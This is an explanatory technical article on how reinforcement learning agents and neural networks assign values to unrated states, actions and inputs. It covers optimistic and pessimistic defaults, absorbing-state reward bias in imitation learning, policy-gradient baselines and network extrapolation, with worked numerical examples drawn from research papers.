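# What value learned systems assign to states and actions nobody has rated

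## Rewards, values and what it means for something to be unrated

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and changes its behavior to increase the total reward. Some rewards are computed by the environment, such as a game with a score, and others come from people's judgments, as in much of the training of language models.

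No learned system gets feedback on everything. A game like chess has more positions than any program will reach, and people have compared only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model could give. A state, action or response is *unrated* if the learner has no reward or human judgment for it. The system still has to rank unrated options against rated ones, and the number it uses for an unrated option is a *default value*. Sometimes a designer chooses this value, but often it is an unplanned result of training.

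### The basic quantities

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. A *state* s is the situation the agent is in, an *action* a is something it can do there, and a *reward* r is the number it receives afterward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. One policy for the thermostat is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

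Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a rule for adding them up. The usual total is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, show that an endless run of rewards of 1 then has a total of 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

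The *Q-value* of an action is the total that the agent can expect from it:

Q(s, a) = the expected G after taking a in state s and following policy π from then on.

An action's Q-value measures how good the action is, including the rewards that come later, so an action with a poor immediate reward can have a high Q-value. A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

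The simplest way to estimate the value of an action is to average the rewards it has brought. For an action the agent has never taken, that average is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so Sutton and Barto use "some default value, such as 0" instead. Their tic-tac-toe player starts every unfinished position at 0.5, a guess that it has a 50% chance of winning.

Q-learning, one of the best-known algorithms in the field, starts from a table of such guesses and corrects one entry after each step:

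Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. The table can start with any numbers, and Q-learning still provably reaches the right values, but only if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair. A pair the agent never tries keeps its starting number.

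That number also affects other estimates. Q-learning updates one estimate from another, which is called *bootstrapping*, and the maximum in the formula includes actions the agent has never tried. Suppose a step brings no reward and leads to a state with two actions, one with a well-tested value of 2 and one untried with a default of 10. With γ at 0.9, the target for the step is 9, whereas the tested action alone would have made it 1.8. The agent's estimate for a step it has taken now depends on a guess about an action it has never tried. Extrapolation error, the error in a value estimate for a state-action pair that is absent or rare in the data, spreads to the rest of the table in this way.

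### Scores learned from comparisons

For most of what people want from a language model, no environment computes a reward, so reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a learned score instead. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. In the standard setup, the episode ends after the response, so there are no later rewards to discount. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a network called the *reward model* learns to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) that fits their choices.

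The link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer the first response, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one) small, which pushes the chosen response's score above the other's.

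The language model then trains to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as, the *reference policy* π₀. The usual yardstick for the distance is the *KL divergence*:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses y drawn from π

The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favors responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. Training maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model nearer its starting point. Lambert explains that the penalty is meant to prevent overoptimization, which is training past the point where a higher learned score goes with worse true quality. If the responses that people compared came from a model much like the reference policy, the penalty also steers training away from many unrated responses.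 This effect is indirect, because the formula uses the reference policy's probabilities and has no record of which responses people have judged.

### Measuring ignorance

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. The other kind, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from randomness in the world itself. For example, seeing a thousand tosses of a fair coin does not help predict the next one.

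The most direct measure is a count N(s, a) of how often the agent has taken action a in state s. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) converts this count into an uncertainty of 1/(N + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε at 0.01, an untried action has an uncertainty of 100, which drops to about 1 after one try and to 0.1 after ten. Counts work well where the same states recur. They are of little use to a robot with a camera, which never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly all its counts would be zero.

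An *ensemble* avoids this problem. The designer trains several networks on the same task, with different random starting weights or different samples of the data, and uses the spread of their answers as the measure of uncertainty. The answers should agree where data are plentiful and can differ where data are missing. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022) notes that this spread can be computed even for states the agent has not visited. But the measure depends on variety among the networks, because similar networks can give the same answer for an input that none of them was trained on. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also cautions that uncertainty estimates from ReLU networks, a common type, can be arbitrary on extreme inputs.

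Even a perfect count or ensemble measures only how little the agent knows about an option, so the option's value has to come from another source.

### Four ways to be unrated

An option can lack a rating for quite different reasons, and what cures one does nothing for another.

The simplest case is an action the agent has never taken or a state it has never visited. Its count is zero, and the agent can fix this by trying the action or visiting the state.

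An agent may visit a state and still not learn its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the agent now receives no number at all. This differs from receiving a zero, which gives the agent information about the reward. It also differs from a task with sparse rewards, where the agent sees every reward and most are zero.

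*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows why this matters with a small example. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin near its left end and a large one far off to the right. It can see a coin's reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The agent starts with the same high default estimate for both coins. It walks to the nearer coin, sees no reward and has no reason to lower its estimate, so it keeps going back. Its visit count rises even though it learns nothing about the reward. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore keep a separate count for environment rewards, which goes up only when the agent observes the reward.

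When people have judged a response only against other responses, its absolute score is undetermined. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 3 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as 103 and 101. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) states the general result that comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt could have its own constant. A score of zero therefore does not mean "neutral", and a response that scores 2 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another. More comparisons of the same sort cannot determine these constants. The paper instead adds information about individual responses, which it calls anchors, and proves that two anchors suffice. That proof holds only on the *support* of the data, the set of prompt-response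 pairs that appear in the data with positive probability.

Finally, an input may be *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the data. An input can be new without being out of distribution. If a new chess position differs by one pawn from a thousand known positions, a network can judge it reasonably well from those positions. But a network that has seen only sunny streets has almost nothing similar to draw on when given a photograph of fog. Both networks return a number, and the number doesn't show whether the data included similar inputs. This problem arises only in systems that generalize, because a table stores each state's value separately and doesn't use similarities between states.

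### A missing reward and a missing value

A default can also stand in for either of two quantities. A *default reward* fills in the missing reward for a single step, while a *default value* replaces a whole Q-value, which covers that step and everything after it. With γ at 0.99, a default reward of 1 adds up to 100 in a place where the agent can stay forever, whereas a default value of 1 is already the total.

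Whether an agent assigns a default reward or a default value to an unrated step can reverse its decision. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues assumes the lowest possible reward wherever it has never observed one, then calculates values from what it has learned about which states follow which. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a step with a hidden reward leads to a state with a known value of 10. With the worst-case default reward, the step has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which makes it attractive to the agent. With the worst-case default value, it has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the agent avoids it. Optimistic methods can also use either kind of default. R-MAX, for example, assumes the maximum reward for whatever the agent has hardly tried. In the standard training of language models on human feedback, the two defaults are the same because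 a response is a single step and its score is its entire value.

### The untried corridor

Suppose an agent repeatedly comes to the same junction and takes one of three corridors. Corridor A has averaged a reward of 6, corridor B has averaged 4, and corridor C is untried. Each trip ends at the far end of the corridor, so reward and value coincide. The designer believes no corridor gives a reward above 10. The agent is greedy and keeps a plain average of the rewards from each corridor it has tried.

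| Default for C | Greedy choice | If C is really worth 8 | If C is really worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Enters C | Keeps using C, 2 better than A on every trip | Ends up 106 worse off than with A, once, then goes back to A |
| 0 | Stays with A | Misses 2 on every trip and never finds out | Avoids the loss and never finds out |
| 7, extrapolated from A and B | Enters C | Same as for 10 | Same as for 10 |

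The default of 10 is *optimistic* because it values the unrated at or above the most it could plausibly be worth. Its great advantage is that the agent discovers its own mistake. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how many trips remain. If the only possibilities are 8 and −100, entering C raises the expected total reward when the chance of 8 exceeds 106/(2n + 106), where n is the number of trips left. This threshold is about 5% with a thousand trips left and 84% with ten. The calculation assumes that the agent survives to go back to A, which it would not do if −100 stood for a fall down a shaft.

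The size of the default also affects how quickly the agent learns to avoid a bad choice. If the Q-learning rule with a step size of 0.1 replaces the plain average, a default of 10 still falls below A's value of 6 after one trip at −100. A default of 50 falls to 35, then 21.5, then 9.35, and drops below A's value only after the fourth trip.

With a default of 0, the agent never enters C, so it never collects the evidence that could correct the default. A *pessimistic* agent, which values anything unrated at or below the least it could plausibly be worth, would also stay out. A default of 0 is too high to be pessimistic, since C might be worth −100, and it keeps the agent out only because A's reward is above 0.

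The 7 in the last row is an *extrapolated* default. Suppose corridor A is three meters wide and B two, so that the payoffs so far have been 2 per meter. C is three and a half meters wide, so the same rule gives 7. If C were one meter wide, the estimate would be 2 and the agent would stay with A. It would also stay with A if the system ignored width and averaged the known corridors, which would give an estimate of 5. All of these estimates fit the evidence, but none is connected to C's real value unless width is. A neural network extrapolates like this whenever it receives an unfamiliar input, usually without anyone having decided which features it should use.

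All of this assumes that the agent observes the reward for C. If it doesn't, the optimistic default loses its merit, because the estimate stays at 10 and the agent takes C on every trip, even if the actual reward is −100 each time. Kazemipour and colleagues describe a similar junction. One way leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe what the third way brings. Their agent tries the third way a sufficient number of times, then assumes it leads to the snake and settles for the gold. If it actually leads to the chest, the agent misses the chest on every later trip, and no further experience would reveal the mistake.

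## Why a default of zero is not neutral

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) proves that untouched starting values affect the rest of the table when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Q-learning then converges to the optimal values of an altered problem.

The altered problem has the same states and actions as the real one, plus an extra state that ends the episode. For an action in the dataset, the probability of each next state matches its recorded frequency. If three of four recorded tries led to the same state, the probability of going there is 3/4. An action missing from the dataset always leads to the extra state and gives a reward equal to that action's starting value.

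Drawing steps at random from the dataset is the same as drawing them from a decision problem with the recorded frequencies, so the usual convergence proof covers the recorded state-action pairs. The unrecorded pairs keep their initial values, and each of these equals the value of receiving a single reward of that size and then ending the episode.

A starting value therefore acts as a reward, and the appeal of a starting value of 0 depends on the other rewards. Suppose a log of trips through the three corridors shows rewards of 6 for A and 4 for B, and contains no trip through C. With a starting value of 0 for C, the agent picks A. If the designer subtracts 10 from the reward for every trip, A and B are then worth −4 and −6, but the table still holds 0 for C, so the agent picks C. The subtraction applies to C as well, so it doesn't change which corridor is best. The agent would soon correct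 its estimate if it could walk through C, but it can't do so if it learns only from the log.

Starting values do not affect the learned value of a policy that takes only recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if an action in a given state always has the same result, the dataset gives the exact value of any such policy. Their theorems apply to values stored in tables. In neural networks, which they tested on a simulated hopping robot, the values of unrecorded actions come from extrapolation rather than from the starting values.

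### What comes after the end

Standard deep Q-learning also assigns a value of zero to everything after the end of an episode by updating its estimate for the last step toward the reward alone.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of −1 per step makes continuing forever worth −10, while ending at once is worth 0, so the agent tries to end the episode as soon as it can. With a reward of +1 per step, continuing forever is worth 10, and the agent avoids ending the episode. The only difference between the two cases is that the reward for each step is 2 higher in the second.

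Adding a constant c to every reward raises the discounted total of a T-step episode by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The ranking of episodes stays the same if they all last forever, because each gains the same amount, but it can change if the agent's choices affect T.

When a designer writes the rewards by hand, the zero at the end can be part of the task, as in a game where scoring stops when the player dies. That zero is more of a problem when the rewards are learned, because the learning method may put their zero point anywhere.

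This happened in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without seeing any rewards. A second network, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and outputs D, its estimated probability that the pair came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, usually by one of two formulas:

- −log(1 − D), which is never negative
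- log D, which is never positive

Both formulas rank individual steps in the same order. But the discriminator rates only steps within an episode, so the *absorbing state*, an imaginary state where the agent stays after the episode ends, implicitly gets a reward of zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this zero is the worst possible reward under the first formula and the best possible under the second.

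The first formula produces a *survival bias*. In the paper's example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives the step back a D of 0, because the expert never takes it. It gives 1/2 to the step from 1 to 2 and 2/3 to the step into the goal. Using natural logarithms, the rewards for these steps are 0, 0.69 and 1.10 respectively. With γ at 0.99, the discounted rewards total 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, so the agent earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

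A better discriminator would not solve this. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, assume a perfect one that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. An agent can copy the expert until the last step, then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. They show that this yields a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.9, the loop yields 4.7R from that point on, while finishing yields R.

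The second formula produces a *termination bias*, because every step gives a negative reward and the agent gets zero once the episode ends. This helps if the agent can end the episode only by completing the task. If it can also end the episode by falling over, it may get a higher total reward by doing that than by continuing.

These biases can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. They used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so every step brought the same positive reward and the demonstrations had no effect. The agent still reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned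 anything.

### Learning a reward for the end

Kostrikov and colleagues repair this by having the discriminator rate the absorbing state too. They append it to the expert's episodes and the agent's, with an extra input that marks it. If experts usually end their episodes and the agent doesn't, the discriminator gives the absorbing state a high reward. The final step's return becomes

r(last step) + γ r(absorbing state) / (1 − γ)

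With γ at 0.99, the discounted sum of the learned reward for the end state is 99 times that reward. Computing this sum directly was much less stable than letting the agent learn it through bootstrapping, so the method uses bootstrapping.

They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People gave the demonstrations through a virtual reality headset. With the positive formula and no reward for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. With the repair, it quickly learned to imitate them. The full method also needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment as earlier methods, because it reuses old experience, a change separate from the repair.

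The repair has a weakness when episodes can end in several ways, because all endings lead to the same absorbing state. In one of Jena and colleagues' tests, the agent faces four doors. Opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. Their version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as opening a door at random.

Jena and colleagues keep the zero at the end and change the formula to log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. A step then has a reward of zero when D is 1/2, meaning the discriminator can't tell whether the step came from the expert. An agent trained with this reward opened the red door 97% of the time. They show that with a perfect discriminator, neither looping nor quitting early can beat following the expert.

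But Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that this formula teaches the agent to end episodes early. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognizes the unskilled agent, so most rewards are negative. The two findings are compatible, since the proof assumes an agent that can already collect positive rewards by copying the expert. Even a formula centered on zero is neutral only once the agent is good enough to earn both positive and negative rewards.

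### Zero labels for unlabeled data

In those experiments the zero did harm because nobody had chosen it to fit the other rewards. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) chose it deliberately in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They had a small set of steps labeled with rewards and a much larger unlabeled set. They shifted the reward scale so that the lowest possible reward was 0, then gave every unlabeled step a reward of 0.

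An unlabeled step gets a default reward of zero, but it can still have a high value if it leads toward a labeled success.

The alternative is to train a network on the labeled steps and use it to predict the missing rewards. The table compares the two methods on Hopper, on mazes that a four-legged robot must cross, and on a robot arm that opens and closes doors and drawers. The labeled data for Hopper and the mazes were 10,000 steps by an expert. The arm's scores are average success rates in percent, and the others use the benchmark's own scale, where higher is better.

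| Task and unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zero rewards | Predicted rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behavior | 77.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, mediocre behavior | 77.1 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
| Medium maze | 17.2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| Large maze | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Doors and drawers | 33.4 | 56.4 | 41.0 | 59.4 |

Zero rewards beat predicted ones in every row and often came close to the true ones. The average for the arm, however, includes one task, closing a door, where predicted rewards reached 99.3% and zero rewards only 12.3%. When Yu and colleagues checked their data for several tasks, about 60% of the unlabeled data had succeeded at the task in question, so zero rewards did not do well merely because the unlabeled steps were failures.

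Giving unlabeled examples a reward of zero can do little damage if every state-action pair has the same fraction of its examples labeled. If that fraction is f and the true reward is r, the average reward is f × r. When f is 10% everywhere, every reward shrinks to a tenth of its size and the best policy stays the best. If f varies, the ranking of actions can change. For example, an action with a reward of 1 and 10% of its examples labeled gets 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 for an action with a reward of 0.4 and half its examples labeled.

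Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how well the resulting policy performs, and it contains a term for this *reward bias*:

Σ (d₀(s, a) − d(s, a)) × (1 − f(s, a)) × r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d₀ is how often a state-action pair appears in the combined data, and d is how often the learned policy visits it. The term is large when the policy avoids steps that earn reward but are mostly unlabeled in the data.

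A second term, the sampling error, measures how much worse the policy is because it has too few examples. It shrinks as data are added and grows with distribution shift, the mismatch between the policy's behavior and the behavior in the data. Adding unlabeled data increases the reward bias but can reduce the sampling error. It is more likely to help on long tasks, because the bias grows with 1/(1 − γ) and the sampling error grows with the square of that factor. When γ is 0.99, the bias is multiplied by 100 and the sampling error by 10,000.

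Predicted rewards have a further problem because they can be too high as well as too low, and training steers the policy toward the steps where they are too high. A default of zero can only err by being too low, since zero is the minimum reward.

The method fails when the extra data add little and the zeros still distort the rewards. With mediocre labeled data for Hopper and random unlabeled data, the score fell from 28.7 to 9.9. Using true rewards on the same data raised it to 38.9, so the zeros caused the drop. On a door-opening task with 152,000 varied labeled steps, adding unlabeled data lowered the success rate from 14.8% to 0%. True rewards did no better than zeros in the table's second row, so the fall there has another cause. Keeping only the unlabeled steps with high estimated values helped in all three cases, raising the results to 33.2 for Hopper, 30.0% for door opening and 78.3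 for the second row.

Some of the successes also have little to do with the rewards. With random labeled data and expert unlabeled data, the Hopper score rose from 9.6 to 95.9, even though every expert step had a reward of 0. The learning method penalizes policies that depart from the data, so it favors copying the expert even if every reward in the dataset is zero.

### Baselines as hidden defaults

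*Policy gradient* methods adjust action probabilities directly and need no table of values. They still need a default, because each update uses the reward for only the action taken but must also set the probabilities of the actions not taken.

A common design gives each action a a number θ(a) and sets the probabilities by the softmax formula, π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(a′). The agent draws an action, sees its reward r and changes the numbers. To steady the updates, designers subtract a *baseline* b from the reward. In the version that Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, analyze, called natural policy gradient, every θ(a) rises by a step size η times a credit:

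- for the action taken, b + (r − b)/π(a)
- for every other action, b

The update assigns a baseline reward, b, to every action the agent did not take. Dividing by π(a), the probability of taking action a, makes each action's average credit equal its true reward for any b, but any single update still depends on b.

Suppose three actions give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, each has a probability of 1/3, and η is 0.1. The agent draws the second action and receives a reward of 0.7.

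| Baseline | Credit for the action taken | Credit for each other action | New probability of the action taken | New probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 0 | 38.2% | 30.9% |
| 0.57, the policy's average reward | 0.97 | 0.57 | 34.2% | 32.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 32.0% | 34.0% |

Using no baseline is the same as using a baseline of 0, and the best action then loses probability because the agent didn't try it. If the baseline is 0.9 instead, the best and worst actions both gain probability because the agent didn't try them. Unlike a starting value in a table, this default lasts for one update, and the next update applies it again to whichever actions the agent doesn't try.

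In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found that low baselines cause *committal* behavior, in which an agent becomes ever more likely to repeat what it has already done. They used the same three rewards and started the agent with a less than 1% chance of choosing the best action. To rule out noise as the explanation, they compared two baselines that make the updates equally noisy, one 0.5 above the variance-minimizing level and one 0.5 below it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some with the lower one settled on the action with a reward of 0.7.

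An agent can provably get stuck forever on the worse of two actions. Suppose the actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline is fixed below zero, say at −1. Choosing the worse action gives a reward of 0, which is still 1 above the baseline, so the agent becomes more likely to choose it again. That probability can approach 1 so fast that the agent has a real chance of never trying the better action again. In 100 runs of 200 steps, between 5% and 22% ended on the worse action, and the share was higher with larger step sizes.

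Even the baseline with the least variance can fail in this way when there are three actions. Chung and colleagues prove that a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, such as 0.8 in the example, always leads to the best action, although its updates are noisier. A designer would have to know the rewards to choose such a baseline. Chung and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. When they lowered the baseline by 1, the agent ended up with a policy that reached no goal. With higher baselines, the agent got better returns, but its policy did not fully converge to the best one.

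The usual baseline in practice is the policy's average reward. Mei and colleagues later proved that, in their setting, an agent using this baseline reaches the best action with probability 1. Without a baseline, an agent whose rewards are all positive may settle on a worse action forever. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so lower variance can't explain the difference.

The baseline affects how fast the agent stops trying other actions. Suppose it keeps drawing the action with reward 0.7. With no baseline, the chance of drawing anything else shrinks exponentially, and the agent may never do so again. If the baseline is the average reward, it approaches 0.7 as that action becomes more likely. The untried actions then get almost the same credit as the one taken, and their combined probability falls no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 +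 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent eventually draws another action. Once it has drawn the action with reward 1 often enough, the average rises above 0.7 and the probability of the 0.7 action starts to fall.

The guarantee does not cover how long learning takes. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, Mei and colleagues gave the second-best action, worth 0.95, a starting probability of 88%. The agent needed about 8 million updates to move to the best action, worth 0.97. The proof also assumes that the agent has access to the policy's true average reward, which in practice a network usually has to estimate.

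## What neural networks output far from their training data

A neural network computes all its outputs from one shared set of weights, whereas a table stores a separate entry for each state and action. Training adjusts the weights to fit the rated inputs, so the network's output for an unrated input is a by-product of fitting the rated ones.

A simple case is a network that computes f(x) = wx + b, with w and b both starting at 0. Suppose the only training example is an input of 1 with a label of 1. Each step of gradient descent raises w and b by equal amounts, and training ends when both are 0.5. The network now outputs 1 for an input of 1, but it also outputs 2 for an input of 3, where a table would still hold its starting value.

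The *neural tangent kernel*, K(x, x′), measures this spillover. It is proportional to how far a small training step on x′ moves the output for x. For the network above it equals xx′ + 1, so a step on the input 1 moves the output for 3 twice as far as the output for 1. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, build on a known result about infinitely wide networks trained to the end on squared error. Averaged over random starting weights, the output for a new input x is

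f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

where X stands for the training inputs and Y for their labels. The output is a sum of the training labels, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the network's design and on where the inputs lie. With the single example above, the formula gives 4/2 × 1 = 2 for the input 3.

### Continuing in a straight line

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), in their hidden units. With one input, such a network computes a chain of straight segments, and the last segment continues forever beyond the last breakpoint. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network fitted to x² on inputs from −3 to 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 at the right edge, so the network continues it as roughly 6x − 9. That gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100.

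A finite number of segments guarantees only that the output becomes linear eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that it does so quickly. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with two layers, trained on squared error, under the idealized conditions of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. For any direction v from the origin and any distance h,

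f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βᵥh as t → ∞

where βᵥ is a fixed slope for that direction. The slope comes within ε of βᵥ once t is of the order of 1/ε, so halving the remaining deviation takes about twice the distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the outputs outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

The network extrapolates correctly if the true function is linear and the training data surround the origin in every direction. If some feature took only positive values in training, the network can get even a linear function wrong where that feature is negative.

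When a network estimates values, its outputs far from the training data depend mostly on the trend at the edge of the data. If the estimates rise toward the edge, they keep rising beyond it without limit, and if they fall, they keep falling. The same network can therefore be optimistic in one direction and pessimistic in another, even though its designer chose neither.

In Rocha and colleagues' test on x², the output of a network of sigmoid units, which have a maximum and a minimum output, leveled off near 20 on one side of the training data and 23 on the other. The true value at the edge of the data was 9, so the network was not just repeating the last value it had learned. The output of a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in language models, grew linearly on both sides.

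An ensemble may not reveal extrapolation errors. Rocha and colleagues trained several ReLU networks on a function that falls with the square of the distance from a center, then tested them at distances outside the training range. The average error was 2.42, but the networks' disagreement was 9% as large because they all extrapolated in the same direction.

In a classifier, linear continuation produces false certainty. The network computes a number for each class, and the softmax formula turns these into probabilities. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the probability of some class as close to 1 as desired. The proof requires only that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in any of the network's linear regions.

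Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and its output for one exceeds its output for the other by 0.01 for each unit of the input's size. At a size of 100 the difference is 1, and the network gives the leading class a probability of 73%. At 1,000 the difference is 10 and the probability is above 99.99%. Dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that the input must be larger before the probability gets this high. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum.

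### Returning to a constant

Experiments on images and text found a different pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that outputs for unfamiliar inputs become more alike and drift toward one value. That value is close to the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would minimize the training loss if the network could not see its input:

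c* = the c that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

Here L is the loss and the yᵢ are the N training labels. The solution depends on the loss, and Kang and colleagues tested three:

- For squared error, it is the average label.
- For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.
- For the Gaussian likelihood loss, where the network predicts a mean and a spread, it is the mean and spread of all the labels together.

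In the corridor example, the optimal constant solution for squared error is the estimate of 5 that ignores width.

They trained on eight datasets and tested each network on inputs that differed from its training data.

| Dataset | Training inputs | Unfamiliar test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Small photos in ten classes | The same kind of photos with noise and other corruptions |
| ImageNet | Photos in 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
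| OfficeHome | Product images | Ordinary photos, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | Living things in 17 classes | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | Objects in 26 classes | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace | Faces labeled with ages | Blurred faces |
| WILDS Amazon | Product reviews | Reviews by other users that the network had misclassified |

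To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The *OOD score* is the average probability that this classifier gives to the correct answer on the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The score is flawed, as they acknowledge, because a test set containing only red cars could score high even if the training set contained many red cars.

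As the OOD score rose, the outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution, with all three losses and with both image and text networks. The Gaussian results are the most informative because the predicted spread grew, whereas it would have shrunk if outputs were just shrinking toward zero. The Amazon result is weaker evidence because the test set contained only misclassified reviews, and a network's predictions tend to be closer to an even guess when they are wrong.

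Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies the incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias, which is the same for every input. After training, the matrices respond strongly only to the few directions that the training inputs use. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so each layer weakens the signal further. If each of five layers passed half the usual signal, 1/32 would remain. An output that usually varied by up to 4 on either side of a bias of 5 would then stay within about 0.13 of 5.

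Their measurements fit this account. The signal shrank in the later layers as images became noisier or more rotated, and the output computed with no signal at a late layer closely matched the optimal constant solution. The theory behind the match is less complete. For a simplified ReLU classifier with two classes and a bias only in its last layer, they prove that the bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias reflects the class frequencies only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

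The pattern has exceptions. *Adversarial* inputs, which an attacker computes by changing an image to raise the network's error, produced stronger signals than normal images of handwritten digits, and outputs farther from the constant. This matters for any agent that searches for high-value actions, because such a search also looks for inputs with extreme outputs. On UTKFace, blurring moved the predicted ages toward the constant, but impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels, moved them away. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

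### When outputs diverge and when they settle

Rocha and colleagues argue that both findings are correct in their own settings. Outputs diverge when a network has few inputs, has no normalization layers and outputs a plain number. A softmax output cannot diverge, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Normalization layers rescale the values inside a network to a standard size, which limits the size of the values that later layers receive. In high-dimensional inputs such as images, unfamiliar features tend to fade until the output depends on little more than the network's biases.

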